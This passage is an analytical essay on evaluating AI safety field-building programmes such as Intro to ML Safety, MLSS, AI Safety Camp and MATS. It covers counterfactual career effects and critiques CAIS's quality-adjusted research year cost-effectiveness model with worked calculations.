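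The teaching assistants' later careers would be poor evidence of the course's effect, even if somebody traced them all, because most of the assistants were presumably interested in ML safety already. Woodside recruited them through his own network and AGISF's online workspace, and he looked for experience in the field. His own career advanced during the programme. He began the summer on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers, and ended it as a CAIS employee, but he was running the course rather than taking it.

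The best-documented student outside CAIS's programmes is the engineer who wrote *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. He completed the course by watching the videos and browsing the review questions. He had already joined Refine, the incubator for new alignment researchers, so the course did not bring him into the field, though it may have affected what he did there.

No published survey of how safety researchers entered the field appears to give a figure for Hendrycks's course. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes a survey of 61 people about AGISF, which, like the MLSS exit survey, recorded what people planned to do after the course. Most intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and only two intended to seek funding.

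### Why a count of alumni would overstate the effect

Many students were interested in safety before they took the course, so even a complete list of their later jobs would not show what effect the course had on them.

In an invented group of 100 graduates, 90 were already interested in safety and 10 were not, roughly as in MLSS. Without the course, 36 of the 90 and none of the 10 would have found work in safety. With it, 40 of the 90 and 2 of the 10 did.

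| | Already interested (90) | New to the subject (10) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In safety work with the course | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| In safety work without it | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Difference | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In this example, only six of the 42 graduates working in AI safety do so because of the course. The organisers could truthfully report that 42% of their graduates worked in AI safety, but crediting the course with all of them would overstate its effect sevenfold. The course changes the careers of 20% of the newcomers but only about 4% of the rest. Real newcomers might respond less, but the example shows why it matters whom a course recruits as well as how many.

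Even six may be too high, because if a graduate takes a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got, the field has gained nobody. But a course may also help people who would have entered the field anyway to arrive a year earlier or do better work, and a comparison of job titles several years later would not show this.

### How Arb Research assessed AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts people interested in safety into small, mentored research teams for a few weeks, has the same difficulty. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research to assess the camp's effect. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many participants had become safety researchers but would not otherwise have joined the field.

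Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all held online and long enough ago for attendees' later careers to be visible. Twenty-one of them had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people with prior research experience in AI or a related field, who might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

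They also surveyed past participants and received 24 replies. Seventeen of the 24 worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Only four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started, while another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. (Holton and Yagudin refer elsewhere to five people who called it pivotal.) Crediting the camp with all 17 would therefore attribute about four times as many careers to it as the participants themselves did.

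People who felt strongly about the camp were probably more likely to answer. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on a range of 5% to 10%, and gave a 70% probability that the rate would fall within it if the camp continued unchanged.

They then calculated the cost of each new researcher. The organisers had proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, on about 100 participants. At the higher budget and a 10% rate, that comes to

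$300,000 ÷ (100 × 0.10) = $30,000

for each new researcher. The lower budget with a 5% rate gives $12,000, and the most extreme combinations give $6,000 and $60,000. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 for a full year. Holton and Yagudin noted that the two kinds of support come at different stages of a career. They did not try to judge how good the new researchers' work was.

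The estimate depends partly on judgement. Some of the people Arb excluded for having research experience may have moved into safety because of the camp, and some of the eight may already have been heading into the field. Searching for publications also misses engineers and policy workers who seldom publish. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, and the camp's organisers could comment on a draft, so Arb was not completely independent. Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected almost every participant to be heading into safety already, and was surprised by how many said they had not been.

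The camp's rate can't be applied to Intro to ML Safety, because writing up a research project is a larger step towards a research career than watching lectures. But CAIS or anyone else could have used the same method. Woodside published a list of MLSS graduates and their final projects, so a researcher could look up what they have written since 2022. Even a rate as high as the camp's would mean only about five of the 63 graduates, so the result would depend heavily on how the researcher judged each case.

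### How MATS follows its alumni

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with established ones, asks its alumni what became of their plans. Its main programme lasted ten weeks in early 2024, and 36 scholars then continued their research in an extension from April to July. About five months after the extension ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of those 36 scholars.

Eleven of the 18 scholars who answered were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. MATS had no answers from the other 18, so the true share working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31% (11 of 36) to 81% (29 of 36). This is still far more information than anyone has published about the students of Intro to ML Safety.

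At the end of the extension, MATS had also asked scholars about their plans, so it could compare some plans with what happened. Many had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. Two people began or continued a doctorate as they had intended, and another co-founded a research organisation.

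These scholars had already spent months doing safety research with a mentor, so the plans of undergraduates at the end of MLSS should be treated with even more caution. MATS also acknowledged that there were fewer jobs in safety than people who wanted them. Where jobs are scarce, training another applicant may change who gets hired more than it changes how much research gets done. MATS still regarded the three unemployed scholars as a partial failure on its part, and planned to help people make backup plans earlier.

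For the programme as a whole, MATS reported 446 fellows over four years and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The figure appears in an invitation to apply for the summer 2026 programme, so MATS had good reason to present its record well. The figure also doesn't measure how many alumni would have worked in the field without MATS. The fellowship is competitive and attracts people who want a career in safety, so many might have entered the field anyway.

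A later analysis by MATS (2026) used 123 responses to an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their opinions of what the programme had done for them were not a controlled estimate of its effect. Programmes that turn applicants away can get a rough comparison by surveying them too. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied for its 2024 extension, so it could have asked the other 14 the same questions. That group would have been small and somewhat weaker, but their careers would have given some idea of how much the extension added.

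### From Intro to ML Safety to a textbook

CAIS's later teaching was for a much wider audience. Its review of 2023 announced a textbook that would draw on safety engineering, economics and philosophy, and said that people could register their interest in a free online course based on it. The book came out in December 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a review of that year, called it the first comprehensive textbook on AI safety that researchers and professors outside ML could follow. The review also reported that the new course had 240 participants, but it does not mention Intro to ML Safety.

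*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) keeps a good deal of the material from Intro to ML Safety, including safety engineering, black swans, adversarial attacks, proxy gaming and cooperation between AI systems. It also covers subjects that the earlier course left out or barely touched, such as competition between AI developers, safety standards, international treaties, and whether access to advanced AI should be centralised.

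The new course also no longer frames safety as a problem within machine learning. The page for the new book and course says safety is "more than just a machine learning problem", and large-scale risks to society are among the main topics from the start. CAIS describes the course as non-technical, so students can take it without knowing any deep learning, but they will not learn to implement an adversarial attack.

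The book is free to read online, and people can also buy a printed copy or listen to an audiobook. By November 2026, Coursera, a large platform for online courses, had a shorter, updated version. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the main risks, and ways to govern it. The material is no longer organized around robustness, monitoring and alignment, which each had a unit in Intro to ML Safety.

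It is unclear whether the older course still runs, because the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does not appear to have announced its closure. The last known virtual programme, described in *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*, ended in August 2023. But in December 2025 *CAIS Field Building*, a list of the center's projects, still described Intro to ML Safety as a programme with discussion groups, mentorship and a small stipend.

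That description is probably out of date. The same list describes the ML Safety Newsletter as monthly, though it had not come out monthly for years. The list also puts the textbook and its course under active projects, but Intro to ML Safety in a separate section of resources for students. The recordings, slides and assignments were still free online in 2026. Anyone starting the course then would most likely have had to study alone, as people outside CAIS's programmes had done since 2022.

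## CAIS's own estimate of value for money

In July 2023 CAIS published an estimate of how much research several field-building programmes, including MLSS, the 2022 summer programme, would produce for their cost. CAIS had commissioned the underlying models to help it decide which programmes to spend money on. Hendrycks gave the analysts some guidance early on and did a little checking later. The analysts called the results a starting point for discussion, and CAIS did not necessarily endorse every number.

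The analysts counted the research each programme led to instead of estimating how far it reduced existential risk, because that would have meant assuming how much a year of research changes the chance of a catastrophe. One can at least find out how many researchers a programme reaches and what they work on. But this measures effort, so a programme can score well even if the research comes to nothing.

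### The quality-adjusted research year

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as its unit. One QARY is a year of work on adversarial robustness by an average research scientist, done now and at the peak of the scientist's career. The paper adjusts the value of other work up or down from this baseline using seven factors.

| Factor | What it measures | When it equals 1 |
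|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Time spent on research | 40 hours a week for 50 weeks |
| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour's work in this type of job | Research scientist |
| Ability | Value of an hour's work by a person this able | Average for the ML research community |
| Relevance | Value of an hour's work on this topic | Adversarial robustness |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | At the peak |
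| Time discount | Value of research at this date | Today |
| Staying in AI | Probability that the person still works in AI | Certain |

To get a participant's total, one multiplies the seven factors at each moment and adds up the results over 60 years:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

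The analysts did this twice, once assuming the programme took place and once assuming it did not. They counted the difference as the programme's benefit, so the model is meant to measure a counterfactual effect.

They gave a simple example. A programme costs $200,000 and supports ten undergraduates, who graduate in two years and retire 58 years after that. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme they work on adversarial robustness, and without it they work on something irrelevant to safety. All the other factors are 1. Each student then contributes

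0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs

and the ten together contribute 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

### How the score for MLSS changed

The analysts then replaced the simple assumptions with more realistic ones in four stages. The table shows the estimates for three programmes at each stage, in QARYs per $1 million. The student group is a hypothetical one at a top university, modelled on groups like those at Harvard and MIT. The stipends pay undergraduates to do ML safety research.

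| Stage | MLSS | Student group | Research stipends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and numbers of students | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career prospects and types of job | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and research topics | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 19 | 140 | 340 |

At the first stage, each student still contributed 1.16 QARYs. MLSS's budget of $330,000 and benefit of 64 QARYs imply about 55 students at $6,000 each. This number is a little below the 63 who graduated because the analysts assessed every programme as if it had not yet happened.

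At the second stage, they replaced the 2% chance with estimates of whether a student would seriously pursue safety research, get into a leading doctoral programme and find a job at a strong research institution. They also gave different jobs different weights. A professor counted as ten scientists, and an engineer or a doctoral student as a tenth of one. They expected somebody who finished a doctorate to be worth about 0.67 of a scientist on average. To see how that could come about, suppose that 20% of doctoral graduates become scientists, 4.5% become professors and 20% become engineers:

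0.20 × 1 + 0.045 × 10 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.67

These percentages are invented, but they show how much the weights matter, since two-thirds of the total comes from the few who become professors. For MLSS, this stage raised the score from 190 to 270.

The third stage added ability and research topics. The analysts put the average MLSS student's ability at about 0.9, slightly below that of the ML research community, which alone would have lowered the score by a tenth. But CAIS considered research on trojans 10 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, and research on power aversion 100 times as relevant. With topics included, the score rose to 1,000, which implies that MLSS raised the average relevance of its students' later research by about 4.

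Under these weights, a graduate who took up adversarial robustness would count for a hundredth as much as an equally able one who took up power aversion. The course gave adversarial robustness its own lecture and programming assignment, but never made power aversion a full part of the syllabus.

The last stage cut the score from 1,000 to 19. Young researchers are less productive than they will be later, and some leave AI altogether, but much of the drop came from the time discount. The analysts valued research 20% less for each year of delay, so a year of work done t years from now counts as 0.8ᵗ of a year done today. An undergraduate with two years of study left might finish a doctorate in about eight years, and 0.8⁸ is roughly 0.17. In the simple example, where 58 years of research give a score of 58, the discount alone would cut the score to 2.9.

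### Why MLSS scored low

The analysts attributed the low score mainly to the "relatively small change" that MLSS made to the relevance of students' later research. The stages of their estimate only partly support this. MLSS did get the smallest boost when the analysts added ability and topics, but the stipends' final score is about 18 times higher, and cost and career prospects account for more of that gap. The 18 is the product of three factors: about 2.9 from the stipends' lower cost per student, 3.3 from their students' better career prospects, and 1.9 from ability and topics.

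CAIS estimated that the student group was about seven times as cost-effective as MLSS. The group cost much less per student, and some of its members were already doing doctorates, so their research would come sooner and be discounted less.

Student groups did better than MLSS in the model because the analysts expected them to move their members further towards relevant topics. The analysts assumed that without either programme, the students would have worked on equally relevant topics. It is plausible that MLSS changed little because so many of its students already cared about AI safety, but that doesn't explain the difference in the model.

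### Comparison with other ways to spend the money

The analysts also assessed programmes for people who were already researchers. The table adds some of these, along with the cost of paying a researcher directly.

| Programme | Cost | Benefit in QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
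| A doctoral student on trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| A scientist on trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| ML safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

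On these figures, the NeurIPS workshop was about 170 times better value than MLSS. The analysts thought it changed participants little, and put its long-term effect on the relevance of a participant's research at 0.1 or less, compared with the 4 or so implied for MLSS. But the workshop cost only about $200 per participant, many participants were professors, and the research they might redirect was already under way. CAIS also gave awards at the workshop to researchers who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers, which the analysts thought might influence what those researchers did next.

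This should have pleased Hendrycks, who had wanted to reach ML researchers from the start, but the result for the social event is a reason to be cautious about the estimate. The analysts counted roughly everyone who stayed more than five minutes. A commenter who read their code calculated that each attendee was worth about half a QARY, which the commenter found surprising for a social event. By the same calculation, a student who had spent the summer on MLSS was worth about 0.12 QARYs.

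If a professor counts as ten scientists, raising the relevance of that professor's research by 0.05 is worth half a QARY every year. Nobody could observe a change that small in one person's work, so the whole result depends on whether the analysts guessed 0.05 or, say, 0.005. They also warned that a party is hard to scale up, so most of a large budget would have to go to other things.

### Where the numbers came from

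The analysts wrote that they had filled in most of their inputs second-hand after "a short moment of thought". They then adjusted them for consistency and to account for differences in belief between CAIS staff and outsiders who ran such programmes. To estimate relevance, they asked people with experience of a programme what its participants had worked on before and after, and weighted the answers by CAIS's opinion of each topic. None of this is a record of what MLSS students went on to do. The analysts said the method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

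When the analysts varied their assumptions about job prospects, labour costs or fixed costs, the result for each student programme changed by less than a factor of three. The results were more sensitive to assumptions about research topics. A 10% chance that a student moves to a topic with a relevance of 100 is worth the same as a 1% chance of moving to one with a relevance of 1,000, and experts disagree about relevance by factors like these. The analysts concluded that two plausible views could produce results a thousandfold apart, which is more than the gap between MLSS and the workshop.

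One commenter asked which inputs came from CAIS's own views and which from surveys or other evidence. A second asked how the analysts had estimated the number of people who changed topic because of the programmes for researchers. An analyst replied that the ranking of those programmes didn't rely heavily on that estimate, because their assumed effects on relevance differed only by a factor of about two, while their costs per participant differed by a factor of about 20. The second commenter was not convinced, and the doubt was reasonable. The factor of two was itself a guess, and the ranking would be different if the workshop had changed 100 times as many minds as the party.

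CAIS was also judging some of its own programmes. It had little reason to be hard on MLSS, so the low score is more believable than a high one would have been. But CAIS had already replaced MLSS in autumn 2022, so the low score did it no harm by the time the estimate came out. The analysts leaned towards optimism about the Atlas Fellowship, an outside programme, because its organisers were too busy to check the figures, but it still came last.

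### Testing the discount

The analysts justified the 20% discount by how research topics grow. If the number of researchers on a new topic grows exponentially, someone who joins when there are three can influence its direction far more than someone who joins when there are 300. The analysts guessed that interpretability would have been a 20% larger field if work on it had begun a year earlier, and they thought even a 30% discount was plausible.

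The analysts argued that existing language models already showed some deception and power-seeking, and that much of the work on them would carry over to their successors. They acknowledged that there was no consensus, and others might say that the best safety research has to wait for more advanced models. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would give up a year of research today for less than a quarter of a year in eight years' time, while someone who applies the analysts' discount would want six years.

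In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside argue that researchers stay useful for longer than methods do, which is a reason for a lower discount. At 20% a year, research in 2022 would have looked worth only about a twentieth as much as research in 2009. Their argument doesn't flatly contradict such a discount, since early researchers also attract later ones, but anyone who expects today's methods to become obsolete should be wary of valuing today's research so much more highly than later research.

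The choice has little effect on how MLSS compares with stipends, because both involve undergraduates. It matters much more in the comparison with direct funding, because the funded scientist does all their work in the first year. With a 10% discount, the simple example would score 7.7 instead of 2.9, while the scientist's score would rise by only about 6%.

### Testing the tenfold weights

Several readers could not see how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. CAIS explained that it had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these gives 100, which falls to about 90 after discounting over the year and to 84 because the scientist's productivity is slightly below its peak.

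The doctoral student has the same two advantages but starts at about half productivity and counts as a tenth of a scientist. In a rough calculation, the authors multiplied 100 by 0.5, 0.1, five years and an average discount of 0.5 to get 12.5. They said that correcting the rounded numbers would give 8.4, but the published figure is 8.7. They defended the low weight for doctoral students by saying that an average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations.

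Another commenter found that ability was set to 1 everywhere in the code and asked where the tenfold figure came from. The published results do include the tenfold figure, since the scientist would otherwise be worth 8.4 QARYs instead of 84.

Without the assumption, a scientist of average ability who spent the year on trojans would score about 17 per $1 million, slightly less than MLSS. A funder can read a scientist's papers before committing $500,000, so it is reasonable to expect someone better than average. But ten times better is a lot to count on, and the claim that MLSS was worse value than hiring a researcher depends on it.

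### What this implies for Intro to ML Safety

The analysts expected Intro to ML Safety to be more cost-effective than MLSS but gave no figure. Intro to ML Safety cost less because its stipends were much smaller and CAIS no longer had to teach deep learning.

Suppose each student cost $1,000 in all, an invented figure that allows for a facilitator and some administration. If the eight-week course did as much for a student's research as MLSS had, about 0.12 QARYs, it would score roughly 120 per $1 million, close to the student group. If it did only a fifth as much, because students spent far fewer hours on it, it would score about 23, hardly better than MLSS. The course would have been a clear improvement on MLSS only if its effect per student fell by much less than its cost per student. CAIS could have gathered some evidence on this by asking students what they were working on a year later.

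### The comparison with AI Safety Camp

Holton, who had assessed AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, tried to connect that work to CAIS's model in a forum comment. Holton assumed that a new researcher does ten years of quality-adjusted research and costs $30,000 to produce, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, and thought this "similar to the CAIS estimates for MLSS". CAIS's final estimate for MLSS was actually 19, about 17 times lower. Its closest figure to 333 was the 340 for undergraduate stipends.

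Another commenter pointed out that 333 was too high anyway, because with a 20% discount even an endless career equals only about five years of research done now, and CAIS's model counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Holton accepted the correction about the discount and reduced the ten years to 4.5. He also assumed that half of the camp's new researchers would become scientists and ignored the other half, which gave about 75. Holton added that a three-year delay before the researchers started work would halve this to around 37.

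That is twice the score for MLSS, but the two numbers still don't measure the same thing. Holton's calculation leaves out the adjustment for research topics that nearly quadrupled MLSS's score. It also uses the upper end of Arb's main cost range. At the lower end, $12,000 per new researcher, the score would rise from 37 to about 94. The camp may well have been better value than MLSS, but these figures don't show by how much.

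### Could the model value a newsletter?

The analysts did not assess the ML Safety Newsletter. In principle, they could have treated its readers like attendees of the NeurIPS social, as many researchers who each change their work very slightly.

Suppose that 1,000 readers are research scientists of average ability, and that the newsletter leads them to move a thousandth of their working time from irrelevant topics to trojans. The relevance of their research rises by 0.01 on average. With the 20% discount, a long career is worth about 4.5 years of present research, so the total benefit is

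1,000 × 0.01 × 4.5 = 45 QARYs

If the newsletter cost $20,000 to write, it would score 2,250 per $1 million, higher than every student programme in the table. If readers shifted only a hundred-thousandth of their time, which no survey could distinguish from the first case, the score would fall to about 22, roughly the same as MLSS.

CAIS would also have needed to know how many of the subscribers were researchers. Some of the likely benefits don't fit the formula. A robustness researcher who learns from the newsletter that a popular test is flawed may do better work on the same topic, but the model bases productivity on career stage. If a government official reads an issue and then writes a better policy, the model doesn't count the benefit, because a QARY includes only research.
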